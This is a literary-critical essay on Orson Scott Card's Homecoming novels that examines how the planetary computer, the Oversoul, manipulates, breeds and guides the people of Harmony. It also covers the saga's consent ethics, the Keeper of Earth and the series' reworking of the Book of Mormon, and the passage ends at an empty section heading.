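The Oversoul can at least teach people. TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue plot devices, describes how the travellers asked the Oversoul about making and using bows. Facts alone would have left them needing practice, so the Oversoul gave them the muscle memory of someone who had already practised, though they still had to hunt for their own food.

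The Oversoul's faulty judgement is a worse problem than its inability to do physical work. It doubts its own conclusions, and it can't settle the doubt because it would have to use the same faulty equipment. It wants instructions from the Keeper of Earth, which, according to Barnes & Noble's description of *Earthborn*, can repair its damaged programming. The travellers have also been dreaming of giant rats and ugly bat-like creatures, and the Oversoul doesn't know what these dreams mean or why the Keeper might have sent them. The Keeper may therefore be communicating with people in a way the Oversoul can't understand, which is another reason to bring them along.

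Earth is a very long way off. The publisher Hachette, describing *The Ships of Earth*, puts the only hope of repair a thousand light-years away. If the ship can't outrun light, at least a thousand years will pass on Harmony before it arrives, and another thousand before a repair could come back. Luet's hundred years of sleep would suit a ship travelling at about 99.5% of the speed of light, because its clocks would then advance by roughly a hundred years while Harmony's advanced by a thousand. (Card doesn't give this calculation.)

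If Harmony has only a thousand years left, as the publishers say, help would arrive about a thousand years too late. The longer deadline in the first novel's prologue might leave just enough time. The Keeper's answer might also travel faster than light, as its dreams seem to. In any case, the sixteen people whom the Oversoul asks to save Harmony will never see it again.

### Getting round the blocks

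The Oversoul has lost some of its memory through age, and blocks and loops in its programming keep it from reaching other parts that still exist.

A loop is a set of instructions that keeps sending a program back to its starting point. Suppose a rule tells the Oversoul to turn from any question about the founders' landing place to the history of the nearest town, and that history begins by mentioning the landing place. The Oversoul could go back and forth between the two for ever. Each step would look like a reasonable response to the one before, so the Oversoul might never realise that it was getting nowhere. But a person who asked the question three times and heard about the same town each time would soon become suspicious.

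According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul's ability to block people is so powerful that at one point the Oversoul blocks itself.

The Index lets people search the Oversoul's memory from outside. According to *Penetrating the Heart of Mormonism*, the Index holds all the memories of Earth, so it is the obvious place to look for a way back there. Zdorab gets past the obstacles through back doors, which are routes into a computer that its builders left open or forgot to close. A block on questions about starships may not stop a question about farming. The founders planted their first crops just south of the landing field, so an archivist who asked where Harmony's farming began would be led very close to the ships. He could also ask which large island had no births, deaths or robberies in forty million years. The Oversoul records everything and kept everyone away from that island, so the gap in its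 records would show him where to look. These two questions only illustrate the method, and Zdorab may have used others.

In Basilica, Issib had worked out that people were losing ideas, and with the Index he can look for the same signs in the Oversoul. People and the Oversoul have different blind spots, so each can notice things the other has missed. This is probably why the Oversoul needs people who can think for themselves as well as people who can carry parts.

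The Oversoul also has to give these people some freedom, because for the first time in forty million years it benefits when people look into what it has hidden. If it distracted Zdorab and Issib every time they came near a closed record, they would never find anything.

### Vusadka and the cloak

The family had lived in the village of Dostatok for eight years before Nafai found the starport at Vusadka and opened it. The Oversoul was guiding them, and its habit of hiding ideas from itself might explain the delay. It had kept people away from Vusadka for so long that it may have become unable to see the place itself. This is a guess, since TV Tropes doesn't specify which idea the Oversoul hid from itself.

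The fourth novel puts the ships on a large island with lush land to the south. Kirkus Reviews puts them in a desert, but the novel is the better authority. Nobody could have wandered in and found them. The founders had also removed the oxygen, which corrodes metal, from the dome that sealed the ships, so anyone who got past the Oversoul's distractions and went inside would have suffocated. When the others start work on the ships, the dome is gone and they can breathe the air.

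The Oversoul makes Nafai the ship's pilot, whom Kirkus Reviews calls the "navigator", and gives him the cloak of the starmaster. According to TV Tropes, the cloak links him to the Oversoul, heals his wounds and lets him operate the founders' machines. It also lengthens his life and lets him throw bolts of electricity strong enough to stun or kill.

Smith describes a gentler power late in the third novel, when advanced technology, presumably the cloak, lets Nafai see into other people's hearts. He weeps when he realises how much pain the women have felt because their husbands treated them as less than full friends and partners. His weeping does him credit, but at fourteen he was furious that the Oversoul could look through his thoughts and pass them on. Now he is looking through other people's thoughts, and the women presumably had no more say in it than he did.

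Nafai wasn't the obvious leader. TV Tropes ranks him fourth among the brothers. The Oversoul later admits that Elemak would have been its first choice if it could have trusted him not to take over the expedition for his own purposes. Mebbekew was too stupid, and Issib's disability ruled him out. If Nafai had refused the cloak, the Oversoul's next candidate was Shedemei.

The Oversoul had planned for Shedemei to fly the ship if Nafai turned down the cloak. This is good evidence that he could refuse, since the Oversoul could read his mind and would hardly have planned for a refusal that it could easily prevent. The plan also made refusing less terrible than it would have been when he stood over Gaballufix. Nobody else was there then to do what the Oversoul wanted, and he believed the whole planet's future depended on him.

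But this would have eased the pressure on Nafai only if he knew about it. If he thought nobody else could do the job, he would have felt he had to accept, whatever the Oversoul had planned. If he did know, he could have refused, but he would have known he was passing the burden to a woman who had never wanted to leave her laboratory, which would have been rather shabby.

Nafai keeps some freedom after he puts on the cloak. In *Earthfall*, when the Oversoul wants to raise a dozen children in secret during the voyage, it can't win Nafai over and tries to get Luet to persuade him. She tells it to persuade him itself, and says he resists because he knows the plan would be a disaster. He also chooses to give the cloak away, and most of his power with it. Blackstone Unlimited's *Earthborn* page says he gave it to Shedemei when he chose to live out his life on Earth, while TV Tropes says he did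 it to prevent a war.

### Steering the generations

Nafai's choice about the cloak looks less free given why he could hear the offer so clearly. Kirkus Reviews describes his family as "bred, trained, and recruited by the Oversoul". When the Oversoul saw that it might break down completely before finishing its work, it began to influence which people had children together, so that their descendants would hear it better.

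According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul's breeding program went on for thousands of years and was also meant to prepare ancestors for a new human population on Earth. Half of the sixteen travellers are blood relatives of at least two others, which would normally be dangerous in a small colony. Related parents are more likely to carry the same faulty gene, and some inherited diseases appear only in children who get that gene from both parents. TV Tropes says the Oversoul had bred such faults out.

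The Oversoul may have needed to influence each couple only very slightly. Animal breeders estimate the change from one generation to the next by multiplying how far the chosen parents are above average by the share of that difference their offspring inherit. Suppose that children inherit 30% of it, and that the Oversoul had 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, to raise one line's average hearing by five standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people usually differ). Only about one person in 3.5 million would have reached that level at the start.

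The Oversoul would need a gain of 0.025 standard deviations in each generation. The parents would have to hear better than average by 0.025 ÷ 0.3, or about a twelfth of a standard deviation. These figures are illustrative, and real breeding is less regular, but they suggest that the Oversoul could have produced someone like Nafai without any couple noticing anything strange.

Basilica's yearly marriage contracts would have made this easier. If the Oversoul made a husband or wife feel a little cold toward the other when the contract ran out, the couple might part and find new partners. Rasa once let her contract with Volemak lapse, married Gaballufix and had two daughters with him. She then went back to Volemak and, according to Barnes & Noble's extract from *The Ships of Earth*, has renewed their marriage every year since Nafai's birth. She may simply have preferred Volemak, but if the Oversoul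 influenced her, she would have had no way to tell.

The breeding fails all three tests of consent. These couples didn't know they were part of a plan, so they couldn't refuse, and the Oversoul interfered with the feelings that guided their choice. Nafai has less to complain about, because without the breeding he would never have been born. But his ancestors would have existed anyway, and some presumably lost a person they would otherwise have married.

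The Oversoul had thousands of years to ask people to take part in its breeding plan, but it asked only the last generation. Its secrecy was partly excusable, since people who knew they were breeding a starship's crew would also know about starships. But it could have told couples that their children would hear it unusually well, without mentioning why it needed them. In a city that honours its Waterseer, many couples would have been delighted.

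According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul also had a plan in case the voyage failed. The site says that Basilica's destruction was partly meant to scatter the people who heard the Oversoul best and spread their genes around the planet, so that later generations would hear it better. A fan wiki is weak evidence for this, but the city does fall and its people do scatter.

### Shedemei's dream

Shedemei's dream of scattering seeds over a desert accurately shows the work she will do, but not that she will lose her laboratory and her city, or that the work itself will disappoint her. In Barnes & Noble's extract, she looks around at the thorn bushes and tells Rasa, "This is not my dream." She also complains that reviving species from stored seeds is agriculture and not science, and she thinks the Oversoul chose her for this easy task only because everyone else in the party is so ignorant.

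Shedemei also suspects that she was brought along to be somebody's wife, because the party had one more man than women after Nafai brought Zdorab, the librarian. She asks Rasa whether she would have brought her if Nafai "hadn't happened to drag the librarian along with him". After a long, stony silence, Rasa answers that they needed Shedemei's skills and that the Oversoul chose her. Shedemei asks whether it was really Rasa who chose her, to make the numbers of men and women equal.

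The colony probably needed Shedemei both as a wife for Zdorab, as she believes, and as a geneticist, as Rasa believes. There are eight men and eight women only if Shedemei and Zdorab both come, and nobody else could use the seeds.

It is hard to say who recruited Shedemei. The Oversoul sent the dream, Rasa asked for a favour, and doing it led to Shedemei's exile. None of this forced her to cross the desert, but together these events led her to set out. She was free to go home, but her conscience kept her from turning back. The Oversoul can read minds and may well have known that she would stay, so it took little risk in leaving the choice to her.

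The same question arises about Issib, whom Rasa leaves out of her list of willing travellers although he is her son. The journey is harder for him than for most, because he has to do without his floats for years. He knows more than most about what the Oversoul is and wants, and he may well have agreed to all of this, but Rasa doesn't say that he did.

### Why it asks

The Oversoul might ask people for help instead of forcing them because it lacks the power to do so, because its builders limited it, or because it values free choice.

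The Oversoul's lack of power explains most of what it does. It can stop a man from building a wagon by blocking his thoughts, but building a good starship takes months of clear thinking from someone who cares whether the life support works. A reluctant engineer might do the work badly, even on purpose, and everyone on board would die. The Oversoul can therefore use force only where it doesn't need someone's best work. It needs Nafai and Issib to think, so it explains things to them. It only needs Elemak to come along and not murder anyone, and he comes because the others leave him no choice.

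There is some evidence that the Oversoul could do more than this. It can put an archer's reflexes into someone who has never held a bow. TV Tropes also describes an ambush in which Elemak and Mebbekew wait for Nafai with arrows. Nafai knowingly walks into it and even asks the Oversoul to help Mebbekew aim, so that everyone will see the cloak heal him. The wiki puts this in the second novel, but Nafai doesn't have the cloak until the third. If the Oversoul can improve a man's aim, it has some influence over his body. But neither case shows that it can make someone decide to do something, since Mebbekew had already decided to shoot and the travellers had asked to learn archery.

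There is less evidence that the builders limited the Oversoul. The prologue of *The Call of Earth* says only that they didn't design it for such direct interference, which doesn't mean they forbade it. The Oversoul does start to interfere directly, and nothing in its programming seems to stop it. According to Open Library's description, it "must interfere directly with individuals on Harmony" to save the planet, so its main command pushes it towards interference. The closed parts of its memory show that the founders knew how to set limits it couldn't remove. But those limits protect secrets, and the founders don't seem to have added one to protect people's choices.

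Smith's claim that the Oversoul never interferes with human freedom supports the third explanation, but "never" can't be right. The Oversoul spent thousands of years interfering with whom people loved, and it steered Moozh by lying to him about what his god wanted. Some of its behaviour does fit the claim, since it lets Luet refuse its plan for the children and it prepared for Nafai to turn down the cloak.

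Smith's own comparison with *The Worthing Saga*, another of Card's books, weakens his case further. In that book, godlike guardians take away people's pain, erase their memories of death and keep them from harming themselves, but stop when they decide that this takes the meaning out of life. The Oversoul, by contrast, wants to be repaired so that it can continue. According to TV Tropes, it hopes that the Keeper will tell it how to keep control of Harmony. If it valued free choice above everything, it could at least have asked the people of Harmony whether they wanted it repaired.

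The Oversoul may still value choice a little, and prefer willing helpers when it loses little by doing so. But its behaviour after Nafai gets the cloak suggests that this isn't its main reason for asking. Once it has a servant who can throw lightning, its next idea is the secret plan for the children. It asks Luet because it needs her help, but it doesn't ask the other parents, who only have to stay asleep.

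Hushidh, whose daughter Dza is one of those children, doesn't know about the plan but guesses that the Oversoul has told Luet to do something terrible. For the first time she thinks of it as an enemy, and she finds that suspicion alone has ended her loyalty. She demands an explanation, gets only silence, and resolves to stop whatever it has planned. She once turned Rashgallivak's soldiers against him with a few words, and the Oversoul still needs most of the people she could turn against it.

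## The Keeper of Earth and Shedemei's watch

Hushidh boards the *Basilica* despite her suspicions. The Oversoul has loaded a complete copy of itself into the ship's computers, while the original stays on Harmony. The last two novels follow the copy.

The copy is no longer tied to the failing satellites, but it has the same errors as the original, so the travellers are still taking advice from a machine with faulty judgement. According to the publisher's synopsis on Risingshadow, the copy can't return to Harmony until the Keeper of Earth repairs it.

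### Two plans for one voyage

The Oversoul now watches a few dozen people, most of them frozen, instead of a planet. It can monitor the ship constantly and talk to anyone awake who can hear it, but it still cannot act physically.

In Macmillan's extract from *Earthfall*, the Oversoul argues to Luet for secretly raising a dozen children during the voyage by comparing the numbers on each side. Elemak's side has four strong men (Elemak, Mebbekew, Obring, and Vas, the husband of Rasa's daughter Sevet) with eight sons between them. Nafai's side has nine boys, but Nafai is the only man the Oversoul expects to be any use in a fight. It also expects Elemak to attack before any of the boys are old enough to matter. Ten years awake on the voyage would make the children old enough. Hushidh's daughter Dza, for instance, would be eight at the launch and eighteen on arrival.

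The Oversoul's count is accurate, but it includes only men and boys, so it leaves out Hushidh, who has beaten soldiers before. Luet objects that the Oversoul also takes the other parents' loyalty for granted. She predicts that people will excuse the Oversoul, since a computer can't be expected to know how humans feel, and blame her and Nafai, who did know.

Elemak's side also plans to wake early, and according to Publishers Weekly, the quarrel turns violent midway through the voyage. TV Tropes describes Elemak ruling by terror, presumably at this point, and holding children hostage. When one of the teenagers asks why no adult stands up to him, the Oversoul, which can't free the hostages itself, explains that the adults don't dare while he has their children.

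It is odd that the Oversoul didn't make Elemak forget the whole idea. Perhaps it tried, but Elemak has resented his brother for so long that he hardly needs to remember a plan to arrive at it again. The Oversoul may also have misjudged him. Either way, Macmillan's blurb overstates the Oversoul's power when it says it is "truly in control of this journey."

According to Publishers Weekly, a mixture of Nafai's powers and the pointlessness of a mutiny in deep space ends the fighting. Both brothers then swear loyalty to Volemak, though TV Tropes notes that everyone knows Elemak will keep his oath only as long as Volemak lives. Luet had thought Volemak too old to be much help, but he keeps the peace for the rest of his life. The family splits after he dies. The Oversoul had said that a split was coming whatever they did, and Luet had said that the plan for the children would cause one, so the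 split doesn't show which of them was right.

### Dreams from a thousand light-years away

The giant rats and bat-like creatures that the travellers dreamed about on Harmony turn out to be real species, the diggers and the angels. Kirkus Reviews notes that neither can do without the other. The Oversoul had no information about them, so the dreams must have come from elsewhere.

They also seem to have traveled faster than light, since they begin soon after the Oversoul decides to send people to Earth, too soon for an ordinary signal to have made the round trip.

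The Keeper could also have sent the dreams at an ordinary speed, long before the people who would dream them existed, if it can see that far ahead. According to TV Tropes, it showed a digger girl Nafai's face a thousand years before he was born. Card prefers the faster signal but doesn't explain how it works, as a reader named Zach complains on Goodreads.

Guidance by dreams differs from blocking in a way that matters a good deal for consent, because the dreamer knows that something has happened to her. She can describe a strange dream to her husband, and he can suggest an ordinary cause, such as something she ate. A trader who has lost the idea of a wagon doesn't know that anything is missing, so he can't discuss it with anyone.

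But dreams often fail. Moozh also dreamed of the flying creatures and the rats, years before anyone had seen one, and his friend decided that the dream was about the Imperator. As far as anyone can tell, the Keeper's message reached him and achieved nothing. Blocking works on anybody, but a dream works only on someone who understands it and cares, so the Oversoul could never have kept Harmony free of wagons by sending dreams.

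The contrast between the Oversoul's blocking and the Keeper's asking is not absolute. The Oversoul also sends dreams, which it used to recruit Volemak and Shedemei. The Keeper can be much harsher than the Oversoul. TV Tropes reports that it drove most of humanity off Earth with a sudden ice age. People may be free to ignore the Keeper's dreams, but they don't know who sends them.

### What the Keeper is

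*Kirkus Reviews* described the Keeper differently as the series went on. Its review of the third novel calls the Keeper "another computer on distant Earth". The review of the fourth calls it only "Oversoul-like", and the review of the last calls it "a sort of Gaean planetary consciousness". The library catalogue WorldCat goes further and calls it "the supreme being".

Card encourages each of these guesses. The founders modelled the Oversoul on the Keeper, so it is natural to assume that the Keeper is a computer too. But Erica, a Goodreads reader, says the earlier books already establish that it isn't a machine, which she thought left only one possible answer. Zach says the explanation comes about fifty pages from the end. Another reader, Phil, took the Keeper to be God but adds that the novel never calls it that, and TV Tropes agrees that Card never says so outright.

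The Keeper can reach minds on another planet, and it cares how humans, angels and diggers treat one another. It is not a computer, and Card lets readers decide whether it is a god or a very old natural power, though he leans heavily towards a god.

### Five centuries in orbit

After Nafai gives Shedemei the cloak, she and Zdorab go back up to the *Basilica*. Cold sleep lets Zdorab outlive everyone else they knew, but he has no cloak to lengthen his life, and he eventually dies. The Oversoul is then her only company. She looks after the planet much as she would a garden.

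The Oversoul can do less on Earth than it did on Harmony. A Romanian text posted on Goodreads, apparently from the opening of *Earthborn*, describes it watching through satellites it has placed around the planet. It has a much smaller population to look after and much weaker means of intervening. The Oversoul can block people's thoughts because Harmony's founders altered human genes. The angels and diggers evolved separately, so it presumably can't block theirs, and a digger could remind a man about wagons if the Oversoul made him forget them.

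Shedemei sleeps most of the time, and the Oversoul wakes her now and then to see how things are going. This limits her, because she wakes only when the Oversoul calls her and sees the ground through its satellites, so she mostly notices what it considers important. The Oversoul therefore has a large influence on when she uses her power.

She would often see dreadful things. The first chapter of *Earthborn*, in Barnes & Noble's extract, is about Akma, a seven-year-old boy whom diggers have enslaved with his family. He works in the maize fields without enough food or water. The day before, an old man dropped dead beside his wife, and the taskmaster beat her for stopping work to kneel over him. Akma's father, Akmaro, has forbidden his followers to fight, because the Keeper doesn't want its children killed. Akma loves his father too much to argue, but he privately thinks the Keeper is a poor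 god if it can't protect its worshippers.

He has a point, and it applies to Shedemei as well, since she can throw lightning and may have been overhead at the time. The Oversoul also let people on Harmony rob and kill one another, but it had the excuse that it was preventing something much worse. Shedemei has no such excuse to give the old man's widow. The best answer is probably that if she used lightning whenever people were cruel, she would soon be ruling the planet. She would also have to settle every quarrel on it, starting with the one between these slaves and their masters, many of whom had been slaves themselves under human kings.

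Other people soon influence Akma's mind, even without a machine. His mother tells him that the man who once dangled him from a tower was later burned to death, and Akma's memory of the event changes until the man is on fire. Then Didul, the handsome son of his father's enemy, stops a taskmaster from hitting him, praises his courage and gives him a good meal, but won't let him take any of it to his parents. Nobody has touched Akma's brain, but he is hardly deciding for himself. Freedom from interference is a matter of degree on Earth, as it was on Harmony. Akma can at least remember the meal and wonder, when he is older, why Didul was so kind.

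### The schoolteacher

Akma grows up to lead a movement to put the diggers back under human rule. The king's four sons support him, which makes him dangerous. Around then, according to Risingshadow, the Keeper sends Shedemei powerful warnings in her dreams, and she decides to go down to the planet and search for the Keeper by serving it.

Shedemei settles among Nafai's descendants and opens a school. She uses her own name, because everyone assumes her parents named her after the legendary Shedemei, known as the One Who Was Never Buried. An old digger woman works out who she is. According to TV Tropes, Shedemei won't admit it for fear that the woman will blurt it out.

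A school has political weight there. In the kingdom where Akma was born, priests kept reading and writing for themselves, and Didul thinks the worst thing Akmaro ever did was teach peasants their letters. The Oversoul had kept knowledge from the people of Harmony for their own good, but Shedemei shares it, and a pupil who can read can check whether the teacher is wrong.

Teaching doesn't stop Akma. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, he and the king's sons have a vision from God, which is really Shedemei in the cloak, and then give up their campaign and go about preaching equality. In between, according to TV Tropes, the Keeper locks Akma in a coma and makes him feel all the pain he has caused, one victim at a time. The Oversoul can tell Shedemei that he is alive and unharmed, but adds that, judging by his brainwaves, he is screaming. Card took the episode from the Book of Mormon,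 where an angel confronts Alma the Younger, who is trying to destroy the church.

The Oversoul on Harmony might have made Akma lose interest early and without pain, if it had dealt with him at all. The Keeper lets him do a great deal of harm and then punishes him horribly. But Akma comes out of it knowing what he did and to whom, so he can apologise and try to make amends. It is still hard to call his change of heart free, because it came from torment in a coma and not from persuasion.

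Shedemei interferes less than either of them. She waits until a movement threatens the whole country, then goes in person to deal with the people responsible and leaves everyone else's thoughts alone. She also knows what it is like to have a dream she didn't ask for take over her life, which no machine could have taught her. She isn't entirely honest, though. Her pupils don't know who is teaching them, and Akma believes she is more than a woman in a remarkable cloak.

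### What becomes of Harmony

The Oversoul finally gets an answer from the Keeper, though Card spends very little time on it. The clearest account is on TV Tropes, which isn't the most reliable source, since it gets the length of Harmony's history wrong by about ten million years. In its version, the Keeper advises the Oversoul to let the people of Harmony do as they like. They will either find their own way back to Earth or destroy themselves, and the Oversoul has already done all it can for them.

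Readers on Goodreads disagree about whether this counts as an ending. Nola Tillman mentions that the Keeper sends Shedemei a last dream, apparently telling her to send a probe back to Harmony. Phil thinks Harmony gets about a paragraph. Jenny H. says the book never explains how the Oversoul's problem was solved. These accounts are compatible if Jenny H. was expecting a repair, because there doesn't seem to be one. The Oversoul went to Earth to learn how to keep guarding Harmony, and the Keeper told it to stop.

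None of them describes later events on Harmony, and Card seems to leave the planet's fate open. The five centuries of searching delayed help further. Unless the ship and the probe can travel faster than light, at least 2,500 years will pass on Harmony between the launch and the probe's arrival, long past the publishers' deadline. By the time the instruction to leave people alone arrives, the old Oversoul may no longer be able to interfere with them.

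Tillman and Phil both see another problem. If the Keeper could send dreams to Harmony all along, it could have given this advice to Luet in her sleep and saved everybody the journey. Perhaps the Oversoul wouldn't have believed a dream. Or perhaps the Keeper wanted humans back on Earth, living with the angels and the diggers, and let the Oversoul think it had to make the trip itself. If so, the Keeper steered the Oversoul much as the Oversoul had steered Moozh.

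The advice is close to what Shedemei told Rasa on the first day out of Basilica, that people have a right to choose even their own destruction. But Shedemei also thought someone should tell them the facts first. If the Oversoul just stops blocking, the people of Harmony will get their wagons back, and in time their bombs, without learning why the Oversoul had kept these things from them.

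## The Oversoul as a stand-in for God

The Keeper's advice to leave people alone would be familiar to a Latter-day Saint. In the Book of Mormon, Lehi tells his son Jacob that people are free to choose "liberty and eternal life" or "captivity and death". Card grew up with that teaching and modelled the saga on the Book of Mormon, with a computer in God's place. A computer in that position ought to respect human freedom about as much as God does, so the Oversoul's treatment of people is a religious question as well as a political one.

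### The scripture underneath

Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saint church, published the Book of Mormon in 1830. Latter-day Saints believe he translated it from metal plates left by ancient American prophets. Historians outside the church generally think he wrote it himself. Card follows the book closely, and a short list can cover many of the counterparts.

| Book of Mormon | Homecoming |
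|---|---|
| Jerusalem, caught between two warlike powers | Basilica, caught between Potokgavan and the Gorayni |
| Lehi, who sees the city's destruction | Volemak |
| Laman and Lemuel, the rebellious elder sons | Elemak and Mebbekew |
| Sam, the loyal third son | Issib |
| Nephi | Nafai |
| The brass plates of Laban | The Index |
| The Jaredites, who reached America earlier | Humans who returned to Earth earlier |
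| Alma the Younger and the king's four sons | Akma and the king's four sons |

Lehi's family also has a brass ball that points the way through the wilderness and works only while they are faithful. The Index, a brass ball full of records, seems to combine this compass with the plates.

Some of the borrowing is easy to miss. In *An Approach to Mythopoeic Fiction*, a speech to a conference on fantasy, Michael Collings (1996) picks out the word "kurelomi" near the start of the first novel. Nafai and Issib look back from the city gates at a road they would have shared with horses, donkeys, mules and "kurelomi" if they had set out ten minutes later. Latter-day Saints would remember the "cureloms", unidentified animals that a rich people in the Book of Mormon keep along with their horses and elephants. Most readers would assume that Card had made up the animal.

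The parallels with the Book of Mormon extend to geography. According to Smith, the travellers land on Earth in Central America, around Tehuantepec, where the scholar John Sorenson placed the book's events. Card also copies Sorenson's idea that the book's directions are a quarter-turn out, and adds Mayan ball courts and the Mayan calendar. The travellers think the land is empty and then learn that others live there. Many defenders of the Book of Mormon believe the same thing happened to Lehi's family, although the book seems to describe an empty land.

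Card also changed things he found unsatisfactory in the Book of Mormon, such as its naming only three women. A reader in an online discussion, *Orson Scott Card's Homecoming series = Book of Mormon?*, recalls him saying at a signing that he wanted to put women into the story. He added Rasa, Luet, Hushidh and Shedemei, and gave them many of the best arguments. But Smith thinks Card also defends the scripture's male leadership by suggesting that nomadic life makes it more or less unavoidable.

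### What Card was trying to do

In a 1985 letter to the journal *Dialogue*, which England (1997) quotes in *Pastwatch*, Card said he would never openly preach the gospel in his fiction. He thought he represented his church's theology best when he did "not speak about it at all". He still expected his beliefs, "both orthodox and unwittingly heretical", to show. England points out that Card was contradicting himself, since he had just begun to publish openly Mormon stories.

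According to Smith, Card has also said that he wants to move readers to value "honor, sacrifice, kindness", and that he doesn't mind if they never learn that some of what moved them came from his church. This aim is more modest than conversion, but it is still an attempt to change people without their quite noticing.

Card's essay "Fantasy and the Believing Reader", which Collings summarises, explains how a story might do this. Card describes three ways to read, which he spells oddly to distinguish them from the ordinary words. An *epick* reader takes a story as true of a group that he belongs to. A *mythick* reader takes it as true of all human beings and measures himself against the characters. A *critick* reader stands back and works out what the story means. Card thinks that critick readers can't properly receive a story written from belief.

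A Latter-day Saint could therefore read Homecoming epickly, as the history of their own people, and anyone else could read it mythickly. According to Card's theory, a reader who asks whether the Oversoul deserves obedience is reading critickly and has already lost touch with the story. This seems too strict, because Shedemei and Hushidh ask the same question in the novels.

Card adds that a reader who believes a story comes away with memories that another person partly controlled. He never stood at the Cracks of Doom in *The Lord of the Rings*, but he remembers it better than his fifth birthday. The women of Basilica's lake also receive memories of other people's experiences, but unlike readers, who can see the author's name, they don't know who has been choosing the memories.

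Card believed that the events of the Book of Mormon had really happened, so he was looking for the motives of people he considered real. In a 1993 speech at Brigham Young University, he argued that a hoax always shows signs of its author's time, and that the Book of Mormon doesn't show signs of Joseph Smith's. One of his examples is a man in the scripture who hands his people's records to a king, whereas Smith, when he wanted support for his translation, sent a friend to show a sample to a scholar. *Orson Scott Card's "Artifact or Artifice"*, an article in a journal that defends the scripture, looks back at the speech after twenty-five years and finds it has held up well.

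Smith argues that the novels make the scripture more believable by giving the characters believable reasons. In a 2009 talk that Deseret News reported, he said Card "can hardly have been unaware" of this effect.

### The charge of plagiarism

Some readers who recognised the plot accused Card of stealing it. He replied in 1993 with an open letter to people "concerned about 'plagiarism' in The Memory of Earth". According to readers in the online discussion, the letter appeared on his website and said that he had used the Book of Mormon on purpose and that this wasn't plagiarism. One reader's friend wrote to him about it and got a form letter, presumably because he had grown tired of the question. England reviewed the open letter together with the novels and a book of Card's essays in *The Book of Mormon as History and Science Fiction* (1994).

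The charge of plagiarism is weak because Card didn't hide his source. He named his hero Nafai, an echo of Nephi, in a book that he knew other Latter-day Saints would read, and his church's missionaries give away the Book of Mormon all over the world. One participant in the discussion compares the novels to Narnia and *Paradise Lost*, which rework the Bible. Another thinks *Paradise Lost* is the better match, because Card keeps the plot as well as the themes.

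Readers who don't know the scripture have a fairer complaint, since they may believe that Card invented the story and never learn that others hold it as sacred history. The person who started the discussion found out from a friend, but he lost little by it and could enjoy the book before he knew.

An online reviewer made a similar complaint about *The Tales of Alvin Maker*, Card's fantasy series about a boy modelled on Joseph Smith, calling it "lifted". Collings replies that C. S. Lewis did more in *Perelandra* than copy Genesis. He adds that nothing in the Book of Mormon prepares a reader for the importance of women in Homecoming, or for an Earth that rats and bats have inherited. The Oversoul supports his case better than either, because putting a machine in charge changes the meaning of every act of obedience in the original plot.

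### Agency

Latter-day Saints believe that God gave everyone agency, the power to choose between good and evil and to answer for the choice. Agency matters so much to them that Busby's *The Most Mormon Magic System* traces the magic in the novels of Brandon Sanderson, another Latter-day Saint, to the same idea.

In the second chapter of 2 Nephi, Lehi explains why people must be able to choose between good and evil. He says there must be "an opposition in all things", because there would be no sweet without bitter and no righteousness without the possibility of wickedness. People have to know good from evil and feel drawn towards each to be able "to act for themselves and not to be acted upon". God will judge them later, which would be unfair if somebody else had made their decisions.

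The Book of Moses, another of the church's scriptures, describes the alternative. Before the world began, Satan offered to save the whole human race so that "one soul shall not be lost", and asked for God's honour in return. God refused because the plan would have destroyed human agency.

This makes the Oversoul an awkward stand-in for God, because the founders of Harmony also wanted a guarantee against disaster and were willing to take choices away from their descendants to get it. A Latter-day Saint might well wonder whether the Oversoul is closer to Satan than to God. But Satan promised to save every soul, which would have meant stopping people from sinning. The Oversoul promises only that the species will survive, and it lets people on Harmony sin as much as they like, though it keeps them from developing fast transport.

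### Does the Oversoul leave people free?

Smith claims that neither the Oversoul nor the Keeper ever interferes with human freedom or moral responsibility. The Oversoul defends itself in a similar way, saying that it limits only the damage people can do.

The best version of this defence is that the Oversoul restricts people's means and leaves their moral choices alone. Without an aircraft, a man on Harmony can still keep his marriage vows or break them, and spare an enemy or kill him. Agency doesn't require the power to do everything. People on Earth can't walk through walls, and this doesn't make them less able to be good. In Lehi's account, most of what God will judge people for doesn't depend on advanced technology.

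Latter-day Saints believe that everyone lived with God as a spirit before birth, and that a "veil" hides the memory, partly so that people can choose by faith and not because they remember the answer. A defender of the Oversoul might say that if God can make everyone forget something that important, the Oversoul can make a trader forget a wagon.

But the spirits who forget are also supposed to have accepted God's plan beforehand. On Harmony, only the founders accepted a plan, and the people who forget came later. The parallel would be closer if God had asked only Adam to accept the plan and never told anyone else about it.

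Blocking also removes one of the most serious moral choices a society can face, which is whether to build a weapon that could kill everybody. A people who could build such a weapon and decided not to would have done something admirable. The people of Harmony can't do this because they never hold the idea long enough to reject it. Lehi thought that people must feel drawn towards both evil and good before they can be said to choose, and the Oversoul keeps the people of Harmony from feeling either pull on this matter.

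The defence fits the breeding plan even less well. According to Smith, Card repeatedly links marriage and children in these novels with the Tree of Life, which in Lehi's dream bears the most desirable fruit in the world. If so, the Oversoul spent thousands of years interfering with the choice the novels value most. It was also steering feelings, which are hardly a means of war.

The Oversoul does somewhat better at respecting the agency of people who resist it. It lets Luet say no, and it never makes Elemak want to kill his brother. The cloak only prevents Elemak from succeeding, much as a strong policeman would. God protects Nephi in the same way, so the Oversoul acts like God here. Elemak keeps his agency in Lehi's sense because he can still choose good or evil, even though he can't choose to be in Basilica.

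Moozh is a harder case, because the Oversoul misled him about what his god wanted. Lehi says that people have been taught enough to know good from evil, but a god who gives false instructions to get the opposite result does not help them tell the two apart.

Smith's claim is therefore about half right. Card is careful to keep people on Harmony mostly responsible for their actions, but the Oversoul does take away some of their freedom. Smith can defend "never" only by defining freedom as whatever the Oversoul hasn't taken.

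His essay also helps explain why Card forgives the Oversoul so much in the novels. He thinks Card uses sacrifice to show that communities matter more than individuals, and that a civilisation survives only if its members will give things up for it. Card has applied this idea outside his fiction, writing in a 1990 essay, as Smith summarises it, that gay people have a sacred duty to sacrifice their desires for the sake of civilisation. Zdorab does this when he marries Shedemei, believing his own desires are unnatural, and Card rewards him with great happiness.

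Nobody forces Zdorab, so he has agency. But his choice is also what the colony needs and what Card thinks he ought to do, which is less comforting. A sacrifice is admirable because the person could have kept what they gave up. The more a community presses someone to make it, the more it resembles an obligation.

### A god with faults

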